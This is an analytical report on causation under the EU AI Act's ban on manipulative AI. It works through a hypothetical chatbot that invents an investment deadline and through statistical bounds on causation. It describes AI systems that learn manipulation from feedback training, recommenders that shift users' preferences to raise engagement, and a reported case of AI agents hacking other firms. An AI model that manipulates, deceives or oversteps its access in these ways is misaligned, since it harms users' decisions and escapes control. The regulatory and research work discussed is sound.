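# Counterfactual Tests for AI Manipulation and the Limits of But-For Causation

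## The legal phrase and the but-for test

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. Some systems face no duties, others must meet requirements on safety or disclosure, and Article 5 bans a short list of practices. Harmful manipulation comes first on that list, in Article 5(1)(a). A company that breaks an Article 5 ban risks the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

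The manipulation ban depends on what an AI system does, what a person decided after dealing with it, and what that person would have decided without that contact. The first difficulty in applying the ban is that no one can observe what the person would have decided.

### What Article 5(1)(a) prohibits

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated version, gives the current text of point (a). The point covers anyone who places on the market, puts into service or uses an AI system that deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative ...". The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of one or more people by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The impairment must also cause them "to take a decision that they would not have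 otherwise taken", in a way that "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" significant harm to the person who decided or to somebody else.

The ban describes a causal chain in which a technique impairs someone's ability to decide, the impairment changes their decision, and the changed decision leads to significant harm.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the same text into four conditions, and a case must meet all of them:

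1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique aims to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect. It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide differently as a result.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

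A "plausible causal link" must also connect the technique, the distortion and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of commentaries on Article 5, treats that link as a separate, fifth condition. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But under them, the Article 5 bans should be read narrowly because the fines are so high, which makes the awkward parts of the wording harder to dismiss.

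The manipulation does not have to be intentional. The European Commission gives the example of a system that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data, or from reinforcement learning on human feedback, where a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. If a company's chatbot learned to pressure customers this way, the company's design documents probably won't mention pressure. An authority would then have to base its case on the chatbot's effect on customers, which makes it harder to avoid asking what they would have done otherwise.

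### The 2026 amendments and the state of enforcement

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The final text (Council of the European Union, 2026) adds two bans to Article 5. Point (ba) concerns AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendment leaves point (a) unchanged.

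Two months before the new bans, the European Commission considered in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) whether point (a) already covered sexual deepfakes. The Commission concluded that it did not, because the systems that make them do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. On this view, point (a) covers harm only when it results from the behaviour of someone the technique has influenced. AI-assisted scams and financial fraud, by contrast, may fall under the ban if the financial harm is significant and has a plausible causal link to the AI system.

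No authority appears to have enforced point (a). The Article 5 bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only on 2 August 2026 by the Commission's account. (The Future of Privacy Forum puts the date a year earlier.) Early in 2026 the Forum knew of no announced action under any of the bans. In March, only eight of the 27 national contact points were on the Commission's list, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The first test of enforcement came in October, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and did not concern manipulation. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms. Any reading of what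 the phrase about decisions requires therefore has to rest on the text, the guidelines and how courts have handled similar questions elsewhere.

### Manipulation, deception and persuasion

Persuasion, deception and manipulation can all change a decision, so a changed decision does not show which one occurred. Persuasion gives people something they can weigh, such as an argument or an accurate figure. Deception gives them false or misleading information, which can lead even someone who reasons well to a wrong conclusion. Manipulation bypasses or impairs their reasoning, for instance by rushing them so that they do not stop to check. Under *Recital 29* of the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a technique can be manipulative even if people notice it, provided they still cannot control or resist it. Lawful advertising is not in itself manipulative under the recital, and the Future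 of Privacy Forum reads the guidelines as also excluding emotional appeals that are open and use accurate information. A false deadline is deceptive because it is untrue and manipulative because it hurries people. The Act treats deception and manipulation alike, and this report uses "manipulative technique" for both.

### The but-for test

Lawyers' standard test for whether one thing caused another is the but-for test, under which A counts as a cause of B only if B would not have happened without A. To apply it, one imagines the same events without A, changing as little else as possible, and asks whether B still happens. Suppose a driver who hasn't paid road tax runs a red light and hits a cyclist. Running the light passes the test, because the cyclist would have crossed safely if the driver had stopped. The unpaid tax fails it, because the car would still have hit the cyclist if the tax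 had been paid.

The imagined part of this exercise is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had something been different. Article 5(1)(a) contains one in the words "would not have otherwise taken", where the decision is B and "otherwise" refers to a world without A. If *d*₁ is the decision a person makes when the technique is present and *d*₀ is the one she would make without it, the phrase requires that *d*₁ ≠ *d*₀. If the two are the same, the technique may have been ugly and may have clouded her judgement, but it did not change her decision.

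Could the phrase be mere emphasis, a long way of saying "influenced"? The neighbouring ban suggests not. Point (b) prohibits AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. It uses nearly the same language about materially distorting behaviour and about significant harm, yet has no clause about a decision the person would not have otherwise taken. If the clause did no work in point (a), its absence from point (b) would be strange. (EU legislation is not always so tidy, so this argument can only carry so much weight.)

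Point (a) also sets different standards for harm and for the decision. Harm may be actual or "reasonably likely", but the technique must actually cause people to take a different decision. The guidelines are looser than the text on this, since they accept effects that are "likely or capable" of materialising. But under the wording of point (a), even a likely effect must be a decision different from the one people would otherwise have made.

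Passing the but-for test is not enough for a breach, because too many causes pass it. Someone who invests her savings would not have done so if she had no savings, if the fund did not exist, or if her internet connection had been down that evening. The savings, the fund and the connection are all but-for causes of her decision, but none is of interest to a regulator. Point (a) also requires the cause to be a manipulative technique, and the word "thereby" means that the technique has to change the decision by impairing the person's ability to make it. An accurate figure that persuades someone to invest can be a but-for cause of the decision and still fall well outside the ban.

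### Ana's investment

Ana keeps her savings in a bank account. A friend has recommended a fund that pays well in good years and can lose a lot in bad ones. Ana asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot gives her accurate figures for the fund's past returns. It also tells her that the fund closes to new investors at midnight, but the fund has no closing date. That evening Ana moves her savings into the fund.

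Three things have pushed Ana towards the fund: her friend's recommendation, the return figures and the deadline. Only the deadline is a manipulative technique.

Several examples in the guidelines involve money, and some are cruder than Ana's case. In one, a chatbot offers fraudulent products. In another, a chatbot's designers build in subliminal cues to push people into damaging financial decisions. Ana's fund, by contrast, is real, and part of what the chatbot told her was true and useful.

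We assume that losing her savings would be significant harm for Ana, and that the fund is risky enough to make a serious loss reasonably likely. We also assume that the chatbot regularly invents deadlines when people hesitate over an investment. This matters because the European Commission accepts that a system which only incidentally produces false information may not be deploying a deceptive technique, particularly if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. Only the third condition remains to be examined.

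In the easy version, Ana has already heard her friend out and read the figures, and she types that she will leave her money where it is. The chatbot replies with the deadline. She worries about missing her chance, does not check whether the fund is really closing, and makes the transfer within ten minutes. Without the deadline, but with the same friend and figures, Ana would have left her money in the bank, as she had just said she would. The deadline therefore passes the but-for test, and it changed her decision by cutting short the checking and thinking that an informed decision needs.

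The figures may well pass the but-for test too, since without them Ana might have ended the conversation before any deadline came up. This does not help the company, because a decision can have many necessary causes and the test only requires that the deadline be one of them.

The answer is much less clear if Ana never said she would keep her money in the bank, and if the figures alone would have convinced her but her friend's recommendation would not. The guidelines describe two alternatives with which her actual decision could be compared. In the passage on manipulative techniques, the alternative is what people would have done without the technique. In the passage on deception, it is what they would have done without the interaction with the AI system. Without the deadline, Ana still sees the figures and invests, so the deadline made no difference and this comparison clears the company.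 Without the conversation, she has only her friend's recommendation and keeps her money in the bank, so the chatbot changed her decision and this comparison does not clear the company.

The but-for test is also hard to apply because no one can observe what Ana would have done without the deadline. In the easy version, she said what she was about to do seconds before the deadline appeared, but real conversations will rarely include such a statement. She can say afterward what she would have done, but she would be describing a choice she never faced, perhaps after losing a lot of money. The company could run an experiment in which some customers see a deadline and others do not. If more of the first group invest, deadlines change some people's decisions, but that result alone would not show whether Ana was one of them.

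Suppose that her friend's recommendation and the deadline would each have been enough to make Ana invest that evening. This is a case of overdetermination, where the outcome would have occurred even if any one of several causes had been absent. Ana would still have invested without the deadline, so the deadline fails the but-for test and the phrase in point (a), read literally, does not cover what happened to her. The company would then avoid a breach in Ana's case only because of a friend it did not know about, and it could have been in breach if it had told the same lie to a customer without such a friend.

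## What the actual decision is compared with

Ana would have invested even without the deadline, but without the conversation she would have left her money in the bank. Both statements can be true of the same evening, so whether she took a decision that she "would not have otherwise taken" depends on what "otherwise" refers to. The condition in point (a) is incomplete until someone specifies the situation to which the actual one is compared.

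The baseline is the situation we choose to compare the actual decision with. If *d*(*b*) is the decision Ana would make under baseline *b*, the condition becomes *d*₁ ≠ *d*(*b*), which can hold for one baseline and fail for another. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) raise the same problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, where they write that nobody can say an AI system influenced a person without first answering "relative to what?"

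### Five baselines for Ana

Suppose that 1,000 people much like Ana talk to the chatbot, which tells them about the same invented deadline, and that 40% of them invest. This rate and the others in the table are hypothetical.

| Baseline | What people do in place of the actual conversation | Share who invest | Effect of the actual chatbot, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | Hear a friend's recommendation and leave it there | 10% | +30 |
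| Web search | Find the return figures and some critical reviews | 22% | +18 |
| Human adviser | Talk to a salesman who earns commission on the fund | 45% | −5 |
| Neutral chatbot | Ask a different AI system, which sets out both sides | 18% | +22 |
| Same chatbot, no false deadline | Have the same conversation without the lie | 30% | +10 |

The chatbot quadruples the number of investors compared with no conversation, but slightly reduces it compared with the salesman. All the rates are correct, so more data would not settle which answer is right.

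The no-conversation baseline looks the simplest but is in practice a mixture of the others, because people with a question about a fund rarely do nothing when a chatbot is unavailable. Some will search the web and some will phone an adviser. The search and adviser baselines are useful to a regulator who wants to know whether chatbots leave people better off than the services they used before. They are odd as a test for a breach, since the company could clear itself by pointing to how pushy human salesmen are. The neutral chatbot baseline sets a standard of balance that point (a) does not impose on anyone. Experimenters also have to choose a baseline. Google DeepMind, for instance, used a set of flip cards in its study of manipulation.

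### The wrongful part of the conduct

Courts face this choice in ordinary accident cases and have a rule for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Smith injures someone while driving a Mercedes at sixty miles an hour in a built-up area. Only the speed makes his driving negligent, so only the speed can be the relevant cause. The natural comparison is therefore with Smith driving the same Mercedes down the same street more slowly. There would also have been no collision if he had stayed at home, but that shows only that the legal act of driving made a difference.

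The rule needs some refinement, because people can usually obey the law in several ways. Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, imagines Jane walking home very drunk along a pavement, in a country where this breaches a duty to other road users. Richard swerves off the road and hits her. His lawyers argue that Jane's breach caused the damage, since she should have stayed off the street in that state. But Jane could also have obeyed the law by drinking less and walking exactly where she was, and Richard's car would still have hit her. Broadbent proposes that the comparison should contain only what the duty demands, and not one particular way of meeting it. Nor should it depart gratuitously from the facts. (Richard could also have avoided swerving by having a stroke five seconds earlier, but nobody needs to consider that.)

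*The Empire Jamaica*, a real shipping case that Broadbent discusses, works the same way. The owners hired an unlicensed pilot, who fell asleep on duty, and the ship crashed. It would not have crashed if they had kept it in port. But they could also have complied by hiring a licensed pilot, and there was no reason to think a licence would have kept him awake. The court held that the breach did not cause the damage.

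Ana's case fits this pattern closely. The company could have complied with point (a) by taking the chatbot offline or by running it without invented deadlines. A regulator who uses the no-conversation baseline assumes that the company would have shut the chatbot down, which is like assuming that the ship would have stayed in port. Broadbent was writing about negligence in English law, and a regulatory ban backed by fines is a different kind of rule. But both raise the question of whether a breach made a difference, so the reasoning seems to apply here too.

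Some philosophers think every causal claim includes a comparison of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes Jonathan Schaffer's contrastive account, on which the full form of a causal claim is "A rather than A* caused B rather than B*". For example, Suzy, who is allergic to coconut, steals a coconut cake from a shop, eats it and falls ill. Stealing the cake rather than leaving empty-handed made her ill, but stealing it rather than paying for it did not, since a cake she had bought would also have made her ill.

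On this account, the two statements about Ana are compatible. Talking to the chatbot rather than to nobody caused her to invest rather than keep her money in the bank. Hearing about a deadline rather than not hearing about one did not. Good enough evidence could establish both claims, but it could not tell a court which of them point (a) is about. Broadbent divides the work in the same way: the choice of comparison is a question of law, and whether the breach made a difference under that comparison is a question of fact. (Other philosophers hold that causation has no built-in comparison, and that context affects only which causes are worth mentioning. A court has to choose a comparison either way.)

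### The same chatbot without the deadline

The rule about wrongful conduct and the word "thereby" in point (a) both support the comparison in the last row of the table, the same system without the technique. "Thereby" means that the technique itself has to change the decision.

With the made-up rates, the actual chatbot raises investment by 30 percentage points over no conversation. The deadline accounts for 10 of those points, and the rest of the conversation, such as the accurate return figures, accounts for 20. A no-conversation baseline attributes all 30 points to the company, including the customers persuaded by true information. A ban on manipulation that used this baseline would come uncomfortably close to banning persuasion. The same-system baseline is also more practical, because a company's engineers can remove deadlines from a chatbot far more easily than they can find out what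 customers would do without the chatbot.

To test what would happen without the deadline, we have to specify what the chatbot would write instead. It might move on to Ana's next question. It might tell her that the fund stays open indefinitely, which is true and may encourage her to wait. It might claim that thousands of people have joined the fund this week, which is another lie. Suppose 30% of people invest if the chatbot moves on, 24% if it tells them the fund stays open, and 39% if it claims that thousands have joined. The deadline then accounts for 10 points, 16 points or 1 point, respectively. Rerunning the conversation from just before the deadline would show what the chatbot tends to write there, but not which reply makes a fair comparison.

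We can exclude the invented crowd, because a company that swaps one lie for another is still breaking the law. The baseline therefore has to leave out every manipulative technique, not only the one in the complaint. Broadbent's approach favours moving on over telling Ana that the fund stays open, since the company could have complied by saying nothing about dates. But if Ana asks whether she needs to hurry, the baseline should include an honest answer.

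Some techniques are also much harder to remove than a deadline. If a companion chatbot spends months making a lonely user feel guilty for logging off, there is no single sentence to delete, and a version that didn't do this might be a different product with different users.

Other systems have no lawful version. One is the guidelines' example of a chatbot that offers fraudulent products, which would have nothing to sell without the deception. Its operator can comply only by not running it, so the right baseline is no interaction. The best way to reconcile the guidelines' two comparisons may be to use the honest version of the system where one could exist, and no interaction where it could not. But the guidelines separate the two comparisons by whether the practice is manipulation or deception. A false deadline is both, so a regulator could cite either passage against Ana's chatbot.

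### Natural preference change

Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos for people's feeds, have tried a baseline that starts from the person rather than the product. They were worried because a recommender designed to keep people engaged over a long period can do better by changing their tastes, since some tastes are easier to satisfy than others.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to detect such changes before a company releases a system. People's tastes change anyway, so comparing users with their earlier selves would be too crude. The paper instead proposes a comparison with "natural preference shifts", which are ideally the changes a person would undergo if she could see all the available content and fully control how her tastes developed. Nobody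 has data on such a person, so the paper uses a recommender that picks items at random as a substitute.

They tested the idea on simulated users, whose preferences they could observe directly, unlike those of real people. A recommender that planned ahead scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for one that considered only the user's next choice. The researchers then scored the same recommendations by users' natural preferences, meaning those they would have had under the random recommender. The forward-planning system fell to −1.09 and the short-sighted one to 2.01. The forward-planning system had scored well on engagement largely because it had changed what its users liked. When the researchers trained it to respect users' initial and natural preferences as well, its engagement score fell to 5.28, but its score by natural preferences rose to 4.57. They deliberately built a setting in which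 changing users' preferences raised engagement, so the results don't measure how much real feeds change anyone. They do show that a system's designers can calculate such a baseline and train against it.

The 2024 paper turns the idea into a general definition. Let θ stand for everything about a person that affects how she evaluates things, including her beliefs and emotions, and let π be the system's way of acting. The system influences her if

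P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop),

where π_noop is a system that never does anything and *H* is the number of time steps. Put simply, the system influences a person if it changes how her outlook is likely to develop. This covers good influence as well as bad, and accurate return figures would count if they changed what Ana believed about the fund. In most of their worked examples, Carroll and colleagues found that a system which had to leave people's natural development unchanged could do no better than do nothing.

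Some people also want a system to change them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, criticise the natural-shift proposal because comparing a user with a baseline won't reveal whether she welcomes a change the recommender caused. They argue that finding out requires learning her meta-preferences, which are her preferences about her own preferences. For example, someone who dislikes exercise may wish she enjoyed it. Article 5 partly addresses this problem by requiring a manipulative technique as well as a changed decision.

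A more basic difficulty is to say what "no recommender" means. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, mention a random feed, a feed in reverse chronological order, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all. People's opinions could develop differently under each of these, and the "natural" course might itself leave them more polarised. Whoever picks one is making a value judgement, even if it looks like a technical choice. (Micah Carroll led or co-led all three papers, so this is partly self-criticism.)

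A lawyer's critique of the AI Act suggests that the problem extends beyond feeds. In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2023) objects that the Act's 2021 draft assumes citizens are independent, rational and self-sufficient, whereas real people make decisions within social relationships and through technology. If so, Ana's opinions would not have developed free of all influence even without the chatbot. She would still have had the friend who recommended the fund, and probably some advertising from her bank.

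This is a serious objection to a natural baseline. It is a much weaker objection to the same-system baseline, which removes only one influence on Ana and keeps her friend and her bank in both versions of the evening.

Long use of a system makes this harder. Suppose the chatbot has spent a year falsely telling Ana that most people her age keep their savings in risky funds, and she has gradually become keen on risk herself. If we remove only the deadline, she is still keen on risk and she invests. To remove all the manipulation, we have to start the baseline a year earlier, before the first false claim. We then still have to estimate her natural preference change, meaning how her attitude to risk would have developed since then without the manipulation.

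### What counts as the same decision

Even with a baseline, we need to know when two decisions count as the same. Without the deadline, Ana might have put the same money into the same fund ten minutes later. If so, is her actual decision one she "would not have otherwise taken"?

If every detail counts, almost any influence on Ana changes her decision. Philosophers call an event fragile if happening at another time or in another way would have made it a different event. Treating events as fragile has strange results. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, so if deaths are fragile, the victim's dinner becomes a cause of his death. In a similar case from Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. Bennett thinks common sense would call the rain a cause of the delay but not of the fire.

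If hardly any detail counts, we get the opposite problem. Ana would probably have invested in something at some point in her life, so if we describe her decision only as "investing in something", no chatbot could ever change it.

A sensible middle course is to compare the decisions in the respects that matter to the harm. Point (a) supports this, because it covers only decisions that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. If the deadline led Ana to invest €20,000 when she would otherwise have invested €5,000 in the same fund on the same evening, the difference in amount matters because it puts another €15,000 at risk.

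The comparison is harder when the deadline changes only the timing of a decision. Suppose Ana invests €20,000 on 1 June at €100 a unit, and that without the deadline she would have invested the same sum on 1 July. By December a unit is worth €60, so her 200 units are worth €12,000 and she has lost €8,000.

If the price was still €100 on 1 July, she would have lost the same €8,000 by waiting. The deadline caused her to invest in June rather than July, but it seems right to treat the two as the same decision because the month made no difference to her loss. If the price had already fallen to €70 by 1 July, she would have bought about 286 units, worth roughly €17,140 in December, and lost about €2,860. Hurrying therefore cost her about €5,140, so here investing in June and investing in July are different decisions.

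This works only in hindsight, because on the evening itself nobody could say whether waiting a month would help or hurt Ana. An authority that relied on likely harm would therefore struggle to base a case on the delay.

Companies will like the argument that a customer would have invested eventually, but it deserves some suspicion when the technique is a false deadline. A false deadline works by taking away time, in this case a month in which Ana might read the fund's documents, ask a second friend or lose interest. To show that she would have invested on 1 July, the company would have to show that she would not have changed her mind during June.

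Decisions are hardest to compare by their reasons. Suppose that without the deadline, Ana would have spent the evening reading about the fund's risks, concluded that she could afford the losses, and invested the same €20,000 before midnight. The fund, the sum and the date would be the same, but she would have invested because she understood and accepted the risk, whereas she actually invested because she was afraid of missing out.

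There is a good case that the company has wronged her anyway. Cohen argues that manipulation is objectionable even when it serves a person's goals, because it deprives her of the chance to reflect. Ashton and Franklin point out that people also have preferences about how their preferences change, and few would choose to have theirs changed by a lie.

But the wording of point (a) makes it hard to call this a different decision. If worse reasons were enough to make a decision different, nearly every impairment would produce a different decision, and the separate requirement of a changed decision would add almost nothing. Ana has therefore probably taken the same decision, so the company avoids a breach in her case despite the lie.

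Her reasons may still matter later. If she had read about the risks, she would have expected some bad years and might have held on through one. Having rushed in, she may sell everything after the first sharp fall. Without the deadline, she might not have made that sale, which could bring a separate loss.

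## From group averages to one person's decision

Suppose an authority has settled that the baseline in Ana's case is the same chatbot without the false deadline, and that the decision is whether she invests in the fund that evening. The company can then run a randomised trial, in which chance alone determines which customers hear about a deadline. With enough customers, the two groups will be much alike in every other way, so a large difference in how many invest must come from the deadline.

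Such a trial cannot show directly whether the deadline changed Ana's decision, but statisticians have worked out what a difference between groups implies about the probability that it did. The result is usually a range, which can be very wide.

### Potential outcomes

Let Y₁ be what a customer does if the chatbot mentions the deadline and Y₀ what she does if it doesn't, where 1 means she invests and 0 means she doesn't. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes. They are yes-or-no versions of *d*₁ and *d*₀ in the but-for test. Ana heard about the deadline and invested, so her Y₁ is 1, but nobody can observe her Y₀. Repeating the conversation next week would not reveal it, because she would already have heard about the deadline and bought the fund.

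The four possible combinations give four types of customer. The moved invest only if they hear about the deadline. The already convinced invest either way, and the immovable stay out either way. The repelled would have invested, but the deadline annoys them or makes them suspicious, so they back out. Ana invested after hearing about the deadline, so she is either moved or already convinced. She took a decision that she "would not have otherwise taken" only if she is moved.

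### Forward and backward persuasion rates

Economists who study persuasion often want to know how well a message works on people who still need persuading. Jun and Lee (2019), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, use the example of Fox News, an American television channel, and votes for Republican presidential candidates. Some viewers would have voted Republican anyway, and winning their votes is only "preaching to the converted". Jun and Lee leave such people out and define the persuasion rate as

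P(Y₁ = 1 | Y₀ = 0).

This is the forward persuasion rate: among people who would not have acted without the message, the share who act because of it. In *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2026), they also define a backward persuasion rate,

P(Y₀ = 0 | Y₁ = 1),

which is the share of people who would not have acted without the message, among those who acted after it.

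The backward rate is the phrase in point (a) expressed as a number. The phrase concerns a decision that someone took under the influence of a technique (Y₁ = 1) and would not have taken otherwise (Y₀ = 0). If we pick one investor at random from those who heard about the deadline, the backward rate is the probability that the phrase is true of her. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the same quantity the probability of necessity. (Read literally, the phrase is true of the repelled as well, because staying out is also a decision. But keeping one's savings in the bank will rarely cause significant harm.)

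The two rates can differ widely. Suppose a deadline puts nobody off and raises the share of customers who invest from 1% to 2%. The forward rate is only about 1%, because nearly everyone who would have stayed out still does. But the backward rate is 50%, because half of the investors would not have invested without the deadline. If the deadline instead raises the share from 90% to 95%, the forward rate is 50% and the backward rate is about 5%. A company that defends itself by saying its deadlines hardly persuade anyone is relying on the forward rate, but the backward rate is the one that matches point (a).

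### What a trial implies about the investors

Suppose that 60% of customers in the trial invest with the deadline and 45% invest without it. The average effect is 15 percentage points. (These figures are not from the earlier table.)

The 60% who invest with the deadline are the moved and the already convinced. The 45% who invest without it are the already convinced and the repelled. If we subtract one from the other, the already convinced cancel out:

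moved − repelled = 60% − 45% = 15%.

The trial therefore fixes the difference between these two groups but not the size of either.

The simplest approach is to make the no-backlash assumption, which is that the message turns nobody away from the action it promotes. The deadline then moves exactly 15% of customers to invest. Without it, 55% would have stayed out, so the forward rate is 15/55, or 27%. The backward rate is 15/60, or 25%, so three in four of those who invested after hearing about the deadline would have invested anyway.

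If we drop the assumption, every additional repelled customer has to be matched by an additional moved one, to keep the difference at 15 points. This can continue until the deadline has moved all 55% of customers who would have stayed out without it, which leaves nobody immovable. The trial is compatible with both extremes and with everything in between:

| Type | Without the deadline | With the deadline | Share if nobody is repelled | Share if as many as possible are repelled |
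|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | Stays out | Invests | 15% | 55% |
| Already convinced | Invests | Invests | 45% | 5% |
| Immovable | Stays out | Stays out | 40% | 0% |
| Repelled | Invests | Stays out | 0% | 40% |

The backward rate therefore lies between 15/60 and 55/60, or 25% and 92%, and the forward rate between 27% and 100%. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. If *p*₁ is the share who act with the message and *p*₀ the share who act without it, then

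max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ ≤ backward rate ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

They also prove that nobody can narrow these bounds without further data or assumptions. A larger trial would not help, because the width of the range does not come from sampling error. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) makes the same point about lawsuits over drugs, where even the best possible data on a drug's effects leave a range.

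Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, warn that forceful or manipulative messages may provoke resistance. For example, a customer who knows that salesmen invent deadlines may well treat a deadline as a reason to leave. The assumption of no backlash is therefore least safe for the techniques that point (a) covers.

Still, the top of the range is hard to believe. Out of every hundred customers, 45 would have invested without the deadline, and it would have to drive away 40 of them. Even a backward rate above 50% would require it to drive away more than 15 of those 45, or over a third, which seems like a lot for one sentence about a closing date. If it drives away 5, the backward rate is 20/60, or 33%.

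### The doubling of risk

American courts have faced the same problem in cases about drugs, vaccines and radiation. *Differential Etiology*, by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, explains that a claimant has to prove both that the exposure can cause the injury in people generally and that it caused hers. The scientific evidence comes mostly from studies of groups.

Some courts apply group data to an individual by asking whether the exposure at least doubled the risk. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes an early example, *Cook v. United States* (1982), which concerned people who developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. The court reasoned that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, a given case among the vaccinated was more likely than not caused by the vaccine.

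This rule follows from the lower bound. If we write the relative risk *p*₁/*p*₀ as RR, the lower bound becomes

1 − 1/RR,

which is exactly 50% when RR is 2. If the risk more than doubles, the probability that the exposure was necessary must exceed 50%, however many people the exposure protected. Tian and Pearl therefore regard the rule as a conservative reading of "more probable than not", provided that the exposed and unexposed groups are otherwise comparable.

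The rule doesn't work in reverse. A relative risk below 2 doesn't show that causation is improbable, as *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, points out. In the deadline trial, RR is 60/45, or 1.33, so the probability of causation is at least 25% but could be as high as 92%. Some courts have nonetheless treated a doubling of the risk as a necessary condition for proving causation, when mathematically it is only a sufficient one. In *Young v. Memorial Hermann* (2009), which Schachtman Law also cites, a federal appeals court held that Texas law requires a doubling.

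Doubling the rate is also much harder for common decisions than for rare diseases. If 45% of customers invest without the deadline, more than 90% would have to invest with it. If over half invest without it, no technique could double the rate.

This matters most when a company has many customers. If 100,000 people hear about the deadline, at least 15,000 of them invest because of it. But if it deters nobody from investing, each of the 60,000 investors has only a 25% chance of being one of those 15,000, so none of them could show from the trial alone that the deadline probably changed her decision.

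### Excess cases and caused cases

Another objection concerns what the trial counts. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, distinguish excess cases of a disease from caused cases, which they call "etiologic". Excess cases would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. Caused cases are those to which the exposure contributed. Every excess case is a caused case, but a caused case is not an excess case if the illness would have occurred later in the study anyway.

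In a hypothetical group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, 24 develop leukaemia within 20 years. Without the radiation, 18 would have. The radiation may have brought every case forward by five years, so that six of the 24 would otherwise have occurred after the study ended. It would then have contributed to all 24 cases. Or it may have triggered leukaemia in six men and had no effect on the rest, in which case it contributed to six of the 24, or 25%. A study would find 24 cases instead of 18 in either situation. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes it as a common fallacy to treat the excess share, here 25%, as the probability that the exposure contributed to a person's illness.

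The length of the study matters for investments too. Suppose 60% of customers have invested by midnight with the deadline and 45% without it, but by the end of the month the figures are 66% and 60%. The lower bound on the backward rate falls from 25% to 9%, because people who would have invested a week later now count as already convinced. Which figure to use depends on whether investing a week later is the same decision as investing by midnight.

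Point (a) covers only excess cases, meaning decisions that people would not otherwise have taken. A regulator who measures excess decisions is therefore measuring what the text covers. Greenland and Robins's distinction is a bigger problem for the but-for test itself, which misses a cause whenever the outcome would have happened anyway.

### Adding records of ordinary use

The company also has records of ordinary conversations, in which the chatbot's own behaviour determined who heard about a deadline. The people who heard about it may differ from those who did not. Researchers usually distrust such records for this reason, but Tian and Pearl showed that the difference can be informative when the records are combined with a trial.

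Suppose that in ordinary use the chatbot invents deadlines only for customers who hesitate. Of every 100 customers, 50 are keen and hear nothing about a deadline, and 40 of them invest. The other 50 hesitate and are told an invented deadline, and 25 of them invest.

The trial showed that 45 in 100 would invest if nobody heard about a deadline. Forty of those are keen customers, so only five can be hesitant. But 25 hesitant customers invested, so at least 20 of them would not have done so without the deadline. Among people who heard about the deadline in ordinary use and invested, the backward rate is therefore at least 80%.

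The same figures rule out the no-backlash assumption. If everyone heard about a deadline, 60 in 100 would invest, made up of 25 hesitant customers and 35 keen ones. But 40 keen customers invest when the chatbot says nothing about a deadline, so hearing about one must deter at least five of them.

The trial alone gave a lower bound of only 25% because it assigned deadlines equally often to keen and hesitant customers. Such a trial can badly understate the effect of a technique when it is used by a system that has learned when to use it.

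Tian and Pearl illustrate the method with an invented lawsuit about Mr A, who chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 1.6% of people die with the drug and 1.4% without it, so the lower bound is 12.5%. Outside the trial, half of all patients take the drug, and 0.2% of them die, compared with 2.8% of those who avoid it. The avoiders who die make up 1.4% of all patients, which is exactly the share who would die if nobody took the drug. It follows that no one who chose the drug would have died without it, so the drug certainly killed Mr A. (Tian and Pearl say that they contrived the numbers to get such a clean result.)

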